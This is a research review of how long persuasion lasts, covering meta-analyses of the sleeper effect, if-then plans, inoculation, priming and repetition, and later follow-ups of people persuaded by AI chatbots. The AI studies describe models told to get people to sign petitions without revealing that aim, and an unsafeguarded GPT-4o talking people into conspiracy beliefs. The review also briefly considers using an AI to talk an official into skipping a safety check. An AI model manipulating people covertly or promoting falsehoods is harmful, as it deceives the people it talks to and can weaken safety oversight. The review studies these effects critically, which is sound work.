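Researchers and journals publish positive results more often than null ones, which inflates the average published effect most when experiments are small. Suppose a message has a true effect of *d* = 0.2, and a thousand teams each test it on 27 treated people and 27 controls. In the sleeper-effect research that Kumkale and Albarracín reviewed, the median group that saw a discounted message had 27 people. The standard error, or the typical size of chance variation in a result, is about √(2/27), or 0.27, so a result must reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant. Only about 100 of the teams get such a result, and their average is 0.68. If only those teams publish, the average published effect will be more than three times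 the true one.

| People per group | Smallest significant effect | Share of teams that find one | Average of those results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.55 | 10% | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 29% | 0.37 |
| 400 | 0.14 | 81% | 0.22 |

Publishing some of the failures only partly corrects the average effect size. If one in five of the other small experiments is also published, the average for groups of 27 is still 0.34.

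The table also suggests a way to detect the problem, because the published effect shrinks as the experiments grow. One common correction, called PEESE, fits this line:

published effect = E + k × (standard error)²

E is the effect that an experiment with no sampling error would find. A line through the top and bottom rows gives E = 0.19, close to the true 0.2. But the effects in small experiments can also really be larger, for example because researchers supervise participants more closely. The correction then removes part of a real effect.

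### The sleeper effect

Kumkale and Albarracín's 72 data sets came from 24 reports, and most of the participants were American students. Agreement with discounted messages rose by an average of 0.08 between the first measurement and the follow-up. People who received no message also moved by 0.08 in the same direction, so on average there was no absolute sleeper effect. There was a relative sleeper effect, because agreement with messages from trusted sources fell by about 0.2.

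The result was better when the cue came after the message and people had the ability or motivation to think about the arguments. Kumkale and Albarracín used three indicators of this:

| Indicator | Rise when the cue came last | Data sets |
|---|---|---|
| People read or heard the message more than once | 0.24 | 11 |
| The topic mattered to them | 0.26 | 10 |
| They already knew a lot about it | 0.25 | 18 |

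When the cue came first, the change was between −0.06 and 0.02 on the same three indicators. Between 14% and 25% of the data sets met the favourable conditions, depending on the indicator. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, a rise of 0.25 is about 6 points, and unexposed people would have risen about 2 points anyway. The difference between those two rises was statistically significant, which makes this the best pooled evidence for an absolute sleeper effect.

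However, the figure of 0.26 rests on only three reports, which supplied all ten data sets with a relevant topic and a final cue. Seven of the data sets were from Gruder's two experiments, two were from the six-week study in which Pratkanis and colleagues repeated Gruder's procedure, and one was from Kumkale and Albarracín's own research. The figure is therefore mostly an estimate of how well Gruder's procedure works.

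Agreement also rose more when the cue was a disclaimer contradicting the message (0.22) than when it was an untrustworthy source (0.02). Every disclaimer came after its message, so order explains part of this gap. Even when people learned about the untrustworthy source after the message, the rise was 0.09 and not clearly different from zero. The textbook account, in which people forget that a claim came from someone they distrust, therefore has less support than the sleeper effect as a whole.

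In theory, the sleeper effect should be largest when a strong message and a strong cue cancel each other at first. Kumkale and Albarracín could not measure the two strengths separately, so they looked at how close the initial effect was to zero. Across 26 data sets, an initial effect that was 0.10 smaller was associated with a later rise that was about 0.05 larger. This fits the theory, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, and Kumkale and Albarracín call the relationship "perhaps a statistical necessity".

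A longer delay did not produce a larger rise in persuasion, so a persuader cannot use the pooled data to predict when the effect will appear.

Kumkale and Albarracín saw no publication bias in their graphs, but they did not calculate a corrected estimate. The bias may be milder than usual in this field, because Gillig and Greenwald published seven failures and Pratkanis and colleagues published many weak results. Nobody seems to have published a newer meta-analysis of the sleeper effect or a large preregistered replication of Gruder's procedure. Until someone does, an effect size of 0.25 is a reasonable guess for favourable conditions and probably too high for most other conditions.

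### If-then plans

The best-known effect size in this research is the average of 0.65 that Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) found across 94 tests in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) put the number of participants at over 8,000, or roughly 90 per test, which is few enough for selective publication to matter a great deal.

Nearly two decades later, Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2025) pooled 642 tests in *The when and how of planning* and found average effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on whether the outcome was a thought, a feeling or an action. According to The Behavioral Scientist's glossary entry on implementation intentions, the average was 0.36 overall and 0.27 for behaviour. The behaviour average is the relevant one for a triggered response, and it is less than half the 2006 figure.

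The two corrections for publication bias produced very different estimates. *Trim-and-fill*, which adds hypothetical missing studies until the results look symmetrical, left the overall average almost unchanged at 0.35. A robust Bayesian method, which averages over several models of how bias might arise, cut it to 0.15, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.22. Trim-and-fill tends to correct too little when journals select for significant results, so the lower figure deserves more weight. That figure is still above zero, but it covers all outcomes together, so it isn't a corrected estimate of the effect on behaviour.

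Research on diet shows a similar decline. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* (Melum and Martiny-Huenger, 2026) lists three earlier estimates for healthy eating, which fell from 0.51 to 0.33 to 0.26. Correcting for publication bias reduced the last to 0.12. The researchers who produced the first estimate had warned that poor control groups might have inflated it.

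Melum and Martiny-Huenger included only plans that linked a recognisable situation to a specific act, and only experiments whose control groups were also encouraged to eat better. In 12 comparisons with 2,399 people, self-reported fruit and vegetable intake was 0.29 portions (about 23 grams) a day higher among people who made these plans. Follow-ups ran from one week to 24 months, but an average over that range doesn't show that a plan still works after two years. People also eat every day, so they have many chances to rehearse the plan.

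Children seem to benefit about as much as adults. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026) reports an average effect of 0.31 across 42 studies with 12,957 participants. The review was a registered report, meaning a journal assessed the analysis plan in advance. The effect was stronger in younger children and, in some analyses, in children with ADHD, so plans may help most when people struggle to control their behaviour.

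Sheeran and colleagues' 2025 review also found larger effects when people were highly motivated, rehearsed the plan and used an explicit if-then format. The finding on motivation supports the theory that a plan serves a goal the person already has. However, this finding comes from comparing different studies, and highly motivated participants may also differ from others in ways besides motivation.

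The finding on format is relevant to whether someone else could supply the plan. Melum and Martiny-Huenger report an average effect size of 0.43 for the 373 comparisons that Sheeran and colleagues classed as true if-then plans. A study could be in that group only if the reviewers could see what its plans said. Melum and Martiny-Huenger object that this requirement favours laboratory experiments in which the researchers wrote the plan, and leaves out many everyday interventions in which people wrote their own. If they are right, the 0.43 is weak evidence about format, but it does suggest that plans written by someone else can work well, at least in a laboratory and for a task the person has accepted.

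### Inoculation

In 2010 John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled 54 tests of inoculation and found that it protected people better than no treatment, with an average effect of 0.43. Most of those experiments, like McGuire's, measured whether a belief survived an attack. Newer studies more often measure how people judge news, and in 2023 Chang Lu and colleagues pooled 42 such studies with 42,530 participants.

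In Lu's analysis, inoculation lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.36 and raised the credibility of true information by 0.20, whereas general suspicion would have lowered both. It improved people's ability to tell the two apart by 0.20, which is considerably smaller than the drop in belief that researchers often report on its own.

Almog Simchon and colleagues addressed the dispute about suspicion more directly by applying signal detection theory, the method behind *d′*, to 33 inoculation experiments. They found that games and videos improved discrimination without making people more inclined to call everything false. This result conflicts with the reanalysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham and with the Canadian replications of the *Bad News* experiment.

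These results may differ because inoculation improves judgement on average, while the original *Bad News* game does so less than other treatments or not at all. Simchon's pool was larger and more varied than the five studies in the critical reanalysis. Sander van der Linden, one of the game's creators, co-authored Simchon's analysis, so an independent repeat would be useful.

The pooled averages are much less useful for judging how long protection lasts, because most experiments test people soon after the treatment. The month-long experiments by Maertens and colleagues remain better evidence for that. There is solid evidence that inoculation works in the short term, but only weak evidence that it protects people for months, and the averages provide no evidence that the protection grows over time.

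### Behavioural priming

Meta-analyses and replications of priming can produce very different results. In 2023, Wenhao Dai and colleagues pooled 351 studies of priming and behaviour and found an average effect of 0.37, which changed little when they adjusted for publication bias. A 2016 meta-analysis by Evan Weingarten and colleagues covered 133 studies in which people saw words related to an action or goal. It found an average effect of about 0.35, with stronger effects for goals that people valued.

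Erik Mac Giolla and colleagues collected 70 close replications of social priming experiments. The effect was smaller than in the original in 94% of them, and only 17% found a significant effect in the same direction. All 12 of these successes were among the 18 replications that involved at least one of the original researchers. Those 18 had an average effect of 0.40, while the 52 run by independent teams had an average effect of 0.002.

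The original researchers may be better at running these experiments. They may also influence the result without meaning to, as Doyen and colleagues' experimenters did when they expected people to walk slowly. A correction based on sample sizes can't detect that kind of error, and it is also less reliable when researchers try several analyses and report only the one that found an effect.

Replicators tend to choose famous and surprising findings, while Dai's set is much broader and may include some real effects, particularly for goals people already value. But a persuader using priming would have to make it work without help from the researchers who discovered it, and independent teams have almost always failed to do that.

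### Illusory truth

The evidence that repetition makes a claim more believable is much stronger. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. An earlier review had found that 96% of studies reported a significant effect, which suggested publication bias, and the smaller studies did show larger effects. After a PEESE correction for this bias, the average effect was still 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44).

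Many of the original papers left out statistics needed for the calculation, so Ye and colleagues estimated them. The average ranged from 0.35 to 0.44, depending on the assumptions about the missing values. An earlier meta-analysis of 51 studies had put it between 0.39 and 0.53, depending on the method, so this average has shrunk far less than the one for if-then plans.

Effects vary widely around the average. Given the variation that Ye and colleagues report, the true effect in a new experiment could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 1.25. Repetition raised belief by 0.41 for ordinary statements but only 0.17 for headlines, which are closer to what people see online.

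Ye and colleagues also grouped the results by the time between first seeing a claim and rating it:

| Delay | Average effect |
|---|---|
| None | 0.46 |
| Later the same day | 0.33 |
| Up to one week | 0.36 |
| More than one week | 0.25 |

The effect measured more than a week later was a little over half the immediate one. This difference may not reflect decay, because each row contains different experiments, and the differences between delays were mostly not significant once Ye and colleagues adjusted for other features. In that adjusted analysis, the effect was somewhat larger within the week than on the same day. Henderson and colleagues found a steady decline, which is better evidence on timing because their experiment followed the same people throughout.

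Repeated claims could nevertheless gain influence over time, because judging whether a claim is true on first seeing it may protect people only briefly. The effect of repetition was only 0.10 when people made that judgment, compared with 0.42 when they did an unrelated task. Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which this protection disappeared after about two days. A person who had thought critically about a claim would then be as susceptible to its repetition as anyone else. This resembles a warning wearing off, and it still requires someone to repeat the claim.

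Clear information that a claim was false reversed the effect, so that people rated repeated claims as less true than new ones, by 0.18 on average. The largest reversal, 1.12, came from telling people at the end of the first session which claims were false, though this estimate is based on only seven results. Simple "false" labels had no reliable effect. Repetition therefore dependably raises belief by a small amount, but it is a poor way to overcome a correction that people have taken in.

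### Which numbers hold up best

Ranked by how well their averages survive correction and independent testing, the five literatures come out in this order:

1. Illusory truth. The average barely changed between meta-analyses and remains clear after correction, and Henderson and colleagues found the effect in a large preregistered experiment.
2. If-then plans. Every correction leaves a positive effect, but its size is uncertain by a factor of more than two.
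3. Inoculation. The short-term effect replicates. Researchers still disagree about how much of it is better judgement, and few have followed people for more than a month.
4. The sleeper effect. The overall average shows no absolute effect, and the favourable figure depends heavily on one procedure.
5. Behavioural priming. The published average is as high as any other, but independent teams cannot reproduce the effects.

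The order of inoculation and if-then plans is debatable because inoculation's average has not been corrected as severely. The ranking also does not measure delay. Illusory truth ranks first, but its influence is strongest immediately. The sleeper effect ranks fourth, although it is the only one of the five in which influence is predicted to grow after a single exposure.

### Popular claims based on the 2006 figure

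Productivity advice still relies on the older, larger estimate for if-then plans. Alfred's guide to if-then planning, from a productivity software company, cites *d* = 0.65 and calls planning one of the most robustly validated techniques in psychology. Week Plan's *What are Implementation Intentions?* (2026), published in July by another software company, cites the same 94 studies to claim that planners follow through roughly twice as often. Insight Decode's *(Behavioural Science) #9 Implementation Intentions* (2026), a blog post from May, puts the figure at two to three times.

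Even the old figure, 0.65, implies a doubling only when few people would have acted without a plan. Suppose people act when their readiness, which follows a bell curve, passes some threshold. An effect of 0.65 would then raise the share who act from 20% to 42%, but if 50% would have acted anyway, it would raise the share to 74%, about one and a half times as many. With the newer average for behaviour, 0.27, a share of 20% would rise to 28%, and with the corrected overall average, 0.15, to 24%.

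## Follow-ups of people persuaded by AI

The averages in the last section come mostly from fixed messages and plans. A conversation with an AI could have a more lasting effect, because the AI can answer each objection as it comes up and the person has to think about the replies. Only a few research teams have later remeasured the attitudes of people an AI persuaded. Most found that the effect had shrunk, often by more than half within two months.

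### AI against expert humans

The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which describes four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a person who tried to change their mind, and then rated the proposal again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

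The researchers tried hard to give the humans a fair chance. They ran a tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who helped choose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The professional canvassers, from a fundraising firm, had typically held around 10,000 such conversations. The best performer in each expert group could win £1,000.

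| Human persuaders | Their immediate effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

As coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old chats. They did not improve significantly.

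The AI's advantage came largely from the amount it wrote. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. This is worrying for public debate, but it gives no sign of a hidden psychological technique that might act later.

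In the fourth experiment, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. AI can also persuade people to sign petitions, so its immediate influence on behaviour isn't limited to small donations.

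In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same proposals again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations (median 10 months).

| Persuader | Right after the chat | 5 to 10 months later | 95% confidence interval for the later effect | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 0.4 to 3.3 | 14% |
| Humans | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | −1.1 to 1.9 | 5% |

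The AI's effect was still detectable, but the humans' was not. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 percentage points, with an interval of 0.5 to 2.4. The shares in the last column are very uncertain. Even if the AI's immediate effect is treated as exact, the interval for its later effect means that between 3% and 26% of the immediate effect could have survived. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore conclude only that the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did. They had not preregistered the follow-up.

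They also argue that people who were just telling researchers what they wanted to hear would not still be doing so months later. That is a good argument about the 1.9 points that lasted, but some of the 11 points that didn't last could still have been politeness or a passing impression.

About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, participants received a new £1 and could again donate some of it. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a measurable effect on donations, and the difference between the two was 1.4 pp (interval −2.2 to 5.0).

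Right after the original chats, participants had rated the AI 15 points higher than the canvassers on questions about forming an implementation intention, the largest gap among seven possible reasons for giving. This is weak evidence that the AI led people to make plans to donate and that the plans failed. Participants rated the AI higher on all seven reasons, which may only mean that they found it convincing, and its instructions were to explain what donations achieve, not to help people make plans.

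### Follow-ups within four months

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports a one-month follow-up of people who had discussed British politics with GPT-4o. The 36% and 42% mentioned earlier are the shares of the persuasive effect that remained for participants' first and second chats. The follow-up covered only one of the study's 19 models, so it can't show whether the most persuasive models also had the longest-lasting effects.

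The result for American voters was similar. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), an AI argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election. According to a referee's summary of an earlier draft, the chats moved candidate preferences by a few points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of this effect (around one point) remained more than a month later. Participants were also hearing about both candidates every day during the election.

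In a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Durable attitude change using active processing*, Sheen (2025) measured the same people more often. In the first experiment, 632 Americans rated the idea of a legal market in kidneys from 1 to 9. Some then exchanged a few short messages with GPT-3.5, which argued in favour, while a control group wrote a paragraph explaining their own view. The effect of the chat relative to the control group was *d* = 0.42 immediately, 0.26 after one week, 0.14 after seven weeks and 0.13 after eighteen. The last two effects were not statistically significant.

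The thesis nevertheless describes the change as persisting at eighteen weeks. This is based on the persuaded participants alone, whose average rating was 4.27, compared with 3.95 before the chat. Since the control group barely moved, some of that rise may well be real. But only 350 people were left by then, about 85 of them controls, too few to settle the question. (The test statistic in the thesis implies that the final effect was closer to 0.18 than 0.13, which doesn't change the conclusion.)

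Sheen also reports that only arguments told as stories still worked at seven weeks. The evidence for this is thin. The change from baseline was *d* = 0.22 for stories and 0.19 for arguments about the general good, and only the first was statistically significant. A direct test found no difference between the types of argument.

The second experiment, with 867 people and the newer GPT-4o, shows why a control group is necessary. A week after the chat, persuaded participants had clearly moved from their starting point, but the controls had also moved somewhat, and the difference between the groups (*d* = 0.13) was not significant. People who said they remembered the chat vividly had changed their minds slightly more. How accurately they could restate an argument from it made no difference, so keeping the new opinion did not seem to depend on remembering the arguments for it.

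A few studies found more persistence. In the best known, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people described a conspiracy theory they believed, and an AI argued against it using facts that addressed their own reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was no higher two months later. The effect may have lasted because participants had learned specific facts about a question they cared about and then heard little to contradict them. People with opinions on taxes or presidential candidates, by contrast, keep hearing opposing arguments.

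*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) also reports an effect that was just as large after 14 days (*g* = 0.41). Talking with a reflective AI made people more willing to accept that their beliefs might be wrong. With 400 participants, though, the estimate is imprecise enough that the effect could have shrunk or grown by half. The AI was also encouraging a habit of mind, which may fade faster or slower than agreement with a particular claim.

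In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with a chatbot that argued either from moral rules or for whatever did the most good overall. Two weeks later, they judged the same dilemmas alone. The gap between the two groups in rule-based thinking had shrunk from *d* = 0.90 to 0.53, and the gap in outcome-based thinking from 0.98 to 0.73.

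Lyu and colleagues call this "only slight decay", which understates the change, since the gaps shrank by 41% and 26% in two weeks. The gaps also combine the effects of two chatbots pushing in opposite directions, so each chatbot's effect compared with no persuasion would probably be smaller. Because the dilemmas were the same each time, some participants may have repeated answers they remembered.

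### A claim that the effect grew

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) go further in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* and say that the effect of a chat strengthened over two weeks. If they were right, this would be the closest finding in AI research to a dormant attitude.

In one study, 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight scenarios were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one scenario, a manager promotes a relative despite her poor performance. After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four scenarios the chatbot tried to shift the participant's judgement, and for the other four it chatted about something neutral, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. Participants rated each scenario again straight afterwards, and 47 of them did so again 14 to 16 days later.

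| Conversation | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The ratings in the first two rows moved slightly further in the chatbot's direction after the conversation, but neither change was close to significant (*p* > 0.99 and *p* = 0.69). The claim that the effect strengthened is based on the later effect size being larger than the earlier one, with both calculated from the first rating. The lenient ratings fell by a further 0.17 points over the two weeks, and so did the ratings after neutral chats.

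The way the chatbot chose its side causes a deeper problem. It argued for leniency if someone's first rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and for a randomly chosen side if it was exactly 5. Regression to the mean would move high and low ratings in the directions the chatbot argued for, even if the chatbot had no effect. The neutral row is a poor check on this because it mixes high and low first ratings, whose drifts largely cancel out.

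Teng and colleagues recognised the problem and divided the neutral scenarios by first rating too. Immediately after the chats, ratings changed in both directions, but only where the chatbot had argued for a change, which is good evidence that the immediate effect was real.

The results from the next two weeks are harder to reconcile with their conclusion. Neutral ratings that had started above 5 now fell significantly (*p* = 0.005), which the researchers attribute to regression to the mean, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered held steady. They take this as proof that the persuasion lasted and was not an artefact. But if the persuaded ratings stay the same and the comparison ratings move towards them, the effect has shrunk. Suppose a chatbot lowers a rating from 7.5 to 7.0 and it stays there, while a similar rating that nobody tried to change drifts from 7.5 to 7.2. The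 effect has fallen from 0.5 points to 0.2. The low ratings showed a similar pattern, but the difference was not significant.

One result in the paper looks even more like a dormant attitude, although most of the change happened on the first day. Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved. Where the chatbot had argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.23 before the chat to 3.94 right after it and 4.25 two weeks later. With 26 people, the increase over the initial rating was significant only at the follow-up, and according to the supplement, people followed the chatbot "only after 14 days". But the further increase after the first day was not significant in itself. When the researchers combined both directions of argument, the chatbot's effect on punishment was detectable on the first day and gone at the follow-up.

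The researchers also suggest that the participants didn't notice the manipulation, since they found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This is indirect evidence at best, because people can enjoy talking to someone who is plainly trying to change their mind, and the researchers didn't ask the participants whether the chatbot had tried to change theirs.

### Repeated conversations

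One conversation may be a poor model of consulting an assistant every day. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, spread several sessions over about two months. They assigned 576 Americans to talk about sustainability with a text chatbot or one of four speaking avatars, or to have no conversation. The avatars were a beluga whale, a generic woman, and likenesses of Greta Thunberg and the actor Emma Watson. Participants then chose one product from each of four pairs in a simulated shop. One product in each pair had less packaging.

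Right after the first session, people who had talked to the beluga chose 0.49 more low-packaging products than the control group. Two months later, before the final session began, the difference was 0.66. None of the other conversations had a significant effect by then.

This isn't delayed growth, because participants could talk to their assigned avatar again in between. A technical fault left too few usable records from that session to isolate its effect. The two figures also come from different groups, since only 287 people returned. Once the researchers adjusted for participants' scores right after the first session and corrected for multiple comparisons, the beluga's remaining advantage was no longer significant. Its effect on environmental attitudes, as opposed to choices, had faded slightly and was not significant either.

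One participant's comment does sound like a triggered response, with shopping as the cue. After the last session, someone who had talked to the beluga reported thinking about refilling or reusing a container with every purchase, and added, "I didn't think it would stick with me but it did." But this is one person's account, and they seemed happy to have the goal that the habit served.

*Talk2AI* covers more conversations over a shorter period. Italian adults discussed the same topic with the same AI model once a week for four weeks, and 770 of the 2,644 who registered completed everything to the required standard. The data could be useful for studying how people argue with an AI over time, but they are badly suited to detecting dormant attitudes. Participants rated their change of opinion after each chat but not before the next one, so the ratings would not separate a change that surfaced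 during the week from the effect of the new chat. The study also had no group that never discussed the topic, and the AI was instructed to point out fallacies and keep to the subject rather than argue for a set position.

### Fast loss, then slow loss

This table puts the measurements in order of delay. The shares are rough, especially where they compare two values of *d*.

| Delay | Study | Right after | Later | Share left |
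|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Sheen, first experiment | *d* = 0.42 | 0.26 | 62% |
| 1 week | Sheen, second experiment | *d* = 0.36 | 0.13, not significant | 36% |
| 2 weeks | Lyu and colleagues | *d* = 0.90 and 0.98 | 0.53 and 0.73 | 59% and 74% |
| 2 weeks | *General Intellectual Humility* | *g* = 0.41 | 0.41 | About 100% |
| 2 weeks | Teng and colleagues | 1.25 points stricter, 0.50 more lenient | 1.48 and 0.67 | Unclear without matched controls |
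| 1 month | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Full effect of a GPT-4o chat | Reduced | 36% and 42% |
| Over 1 month | Lin and colleagues | A few points | Reduced | About a third |
| 7 weeks | Sheen, first experiment | *d* = 0.42 | 0.14, not significant | 33% |
| 2 months | Costello, Pennycook and Rand | Belief down about 20% | Undiminished | About 100% |
| 2 months | Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, beluga | 0.49 more products | 0.66 | Unclear, because of a session in between |
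| 18 weeks | Sheen, first experiment | *d* = 0.42 | 0.13, not significant | 31% |
| 4.5 months | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, donations | 21.3 pp | Not detectable | Unknown |
| 5 to 10 months | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, attitudes | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 14% |

The two large studies of British political opinions found that about 40% of the effect remained after one month and 14% after roughly ten. A constant monthly rate of loss can't produce both figures. If only 40% of the effect survived each month, about 0.01% (0.4 to the tenth power) would remain after ten months, and an effect of 12.9 points would have shrunk to about a thousandth of a point, not 1.9 points.

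Working backwards doesn't help. To leave 14% after ten months, a constant loss would have to be about 18% a month, and then 82% of the effect would survive the first month. Both figures fit only if people lose much of the effect early and the rest slowly:

| Assumed pattern | After 1 month | After 5 months | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of what remains is lost every month | 40% | 1% | 0.01% |
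| 18% of what remains is lost every month | 82% | 37% | 14% |
| 55% vanishes in the first weeks, and the rest shrinks by 11% a month | 40% | 25% | 14% |

The last row is only one of many curves that would pass through the two points, and the points come from different studies. The 2025 follow-up tested GPT-4o, while the 2026 one tested several newer models, instructed to supply as much information as possible, on different issues. If the effects of the 2026 conversations faded more slowly from the start, the middle row could be right for them.

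Sheen avoided this problem by following the same people throughout, and found a similar pattern. The effect shrank by 38% in the first week. At that weekly rate, almost nothing would have remained after eighteen weeks, but the estimate was still about a third of the original. This is weak support because so few participants remained by then, but the effect of the inoculation text described earlier faded in the same way.

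When the effect fades slowly after the first month, a single conversation matters for longer than one would expect from the first month alone. This is still persistence rather than a delayed effect, because a survey taken right after the conversation would have found it.

### Correcting what an AI has taught

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can be talked out of a false belief that an AI has just talked them into. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards then argued for or against it. The AI was about as good at misleading people as at informing them. Belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued in favour and fell by 12.1 when it argued against.

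The researchers then debriefed the participants the AI had misled, and an AI rebutted each false claim in a second conversation. Belief dropped by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its starting level. With the standard GPT-4o, belief had risen by 11.9 points and ended 3.2 points below its starting level. One participant was 49% confident at the start that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, 99% confident after the first conversation, and 10% confident at the end.

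These beliefs could clearly still be changed. But the correction came within minutes and answered the exact claims the person had just read. Someone misled by a chatbot at home might hear only a general rebuttal weeks later, or none. The reversal that Costello and colleagues report was also immediate, and the fact-checking experiments described earlier found that most of a correction's benefit can be gone within two weeks. It will be hard to measure how long AI-promoted conspiracy beliefs last without a correction, because researchers can't ethically leave people misled to find out.

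The procedure happens to resemble Gruder's experiments on the sleeper effect, where the contradiction also came last. There would be an absolute sleeper effect if, a month later, the same participants believed the theory more than similar people who had never discussed it. A rise of five or six points would not be enough, because it would only return them to where they began.

### What an average can hide

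None of these studies was designed to find a sleeper effect, which would require a convincing conversation followed by a reason to distrust it. The researchers mostly set out to persuade people and measure how long the effect lasted. In the comparison with human experts, participants didn't know whether they were talking to an AI, so they had no particular reason to discount what they were told. The results show how an effect fades when people accept the message at first, but they are not evidence that people who reject a message will keep rejecting it.

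Most of the studies surveyed people only once after the day of the chat, so they could also have missed a temporary rise in the effect. In the worked model of differential decay, the discounted message has its greatest influence after 3.7 weeks, and by ten months its effect has fallen to about a twentieth of a point.

Averages also hide differences between individuals. Suppose a chat moves each of 100 people by 10 points. Ten months later, 90 of them are back where they started and the other 10 are 20 points from where they started. The average effect has fallen from 10 points to 2, which looks like ordinary decay, but the effect has doubled in a tenth of the group. The 1.9 points that remained in the 2026 follow-up could come from a small shift in many people or a large shift in a few. The difference may not matter much to someone trying to influence the public, but it matters a great deal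 to someone trying to influence one official, because the average is little help in predicting whether a particular person will be among those few.

Some ratings rise by chance in any group, so finding people whose ratings rose wouldn't be enough to show a delayed effect. A better check would be whether large late rises are more common among persuaded people than among controls who started from similar ratings. Hackenburg and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could check this without running a new experiment.

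A direct test of the sleeper effect would need new participants. Some would have a persuasive chat with an AI and others a neutral one. Researchers would then tell half of each group that the AI was unreliable on the topic. They would state in advance when they expected agreement to rise, then survey everyone the same day and again after about two, four and eight weeks. They would also have to check that the warning cancelled the chat's effect on the first day, because many older experiments failed at this step.

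## Tests of AI on actions, labels and warnings

An AI has to get people to act, not just agree, to cause a triggered response, and it has to make an argument that people at first discount to cause a sleeper effect. Researchers have recently tested AI persuasion on actions, as well as labels and warnings that might make people discount what an AI tells them. They almost always measured the result in the same session.

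### Signing petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of AI's effect on actions. In two preregistered experiments, 14,779 British adults chatted for about seven minutes with models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models had instructions to get them to sign a petition without revealing that aim. The petitions were real, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. To count as having signed, people had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

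The persuasive chat raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points over a neutral chat in the first experiment and by 19.7 points in the second. These are large effects, but the researchers paid people to have the conversation, and signing a petition takes little effort.

The second experiment compared eight strategies, which raised signing by 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points. Supplying facts about the issue had the smallest effect, and letting the AI mix all the techniques had the largest. A strategy built on if-then plans came second at 21.2 points, only 1.5 above the overall figure. With about 1,000 people per strategy, two equally effective strategies could easily differ by 2 points by chance, so the plans may have added nothing to an ordinary persuasive chat.

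People could sign as soon as the chat ended, so this experiment did not test a delayed trigger. The only cue was the survey's invitation to sign, which everyone saw whether or not they had made a plan. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months, but that experiment had no planned cue either.

In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the rise in signing was concentrated among people who already supported the petition, while attitudes changed mainly among people who didn't. The AI mostly got people to do something they already favoured, as the theory of if-then plans would predict. An official who already finds safety checks tiresome might therefore be easy to talk into skipping one, but the result gives much less reason to worry about an official who believes in the checks.

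The conditions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Both estimates are imprecise. With only eight strategies, the true correlation in the second experiment could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The correlations also compare conditions rather than people, so individuals who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign.

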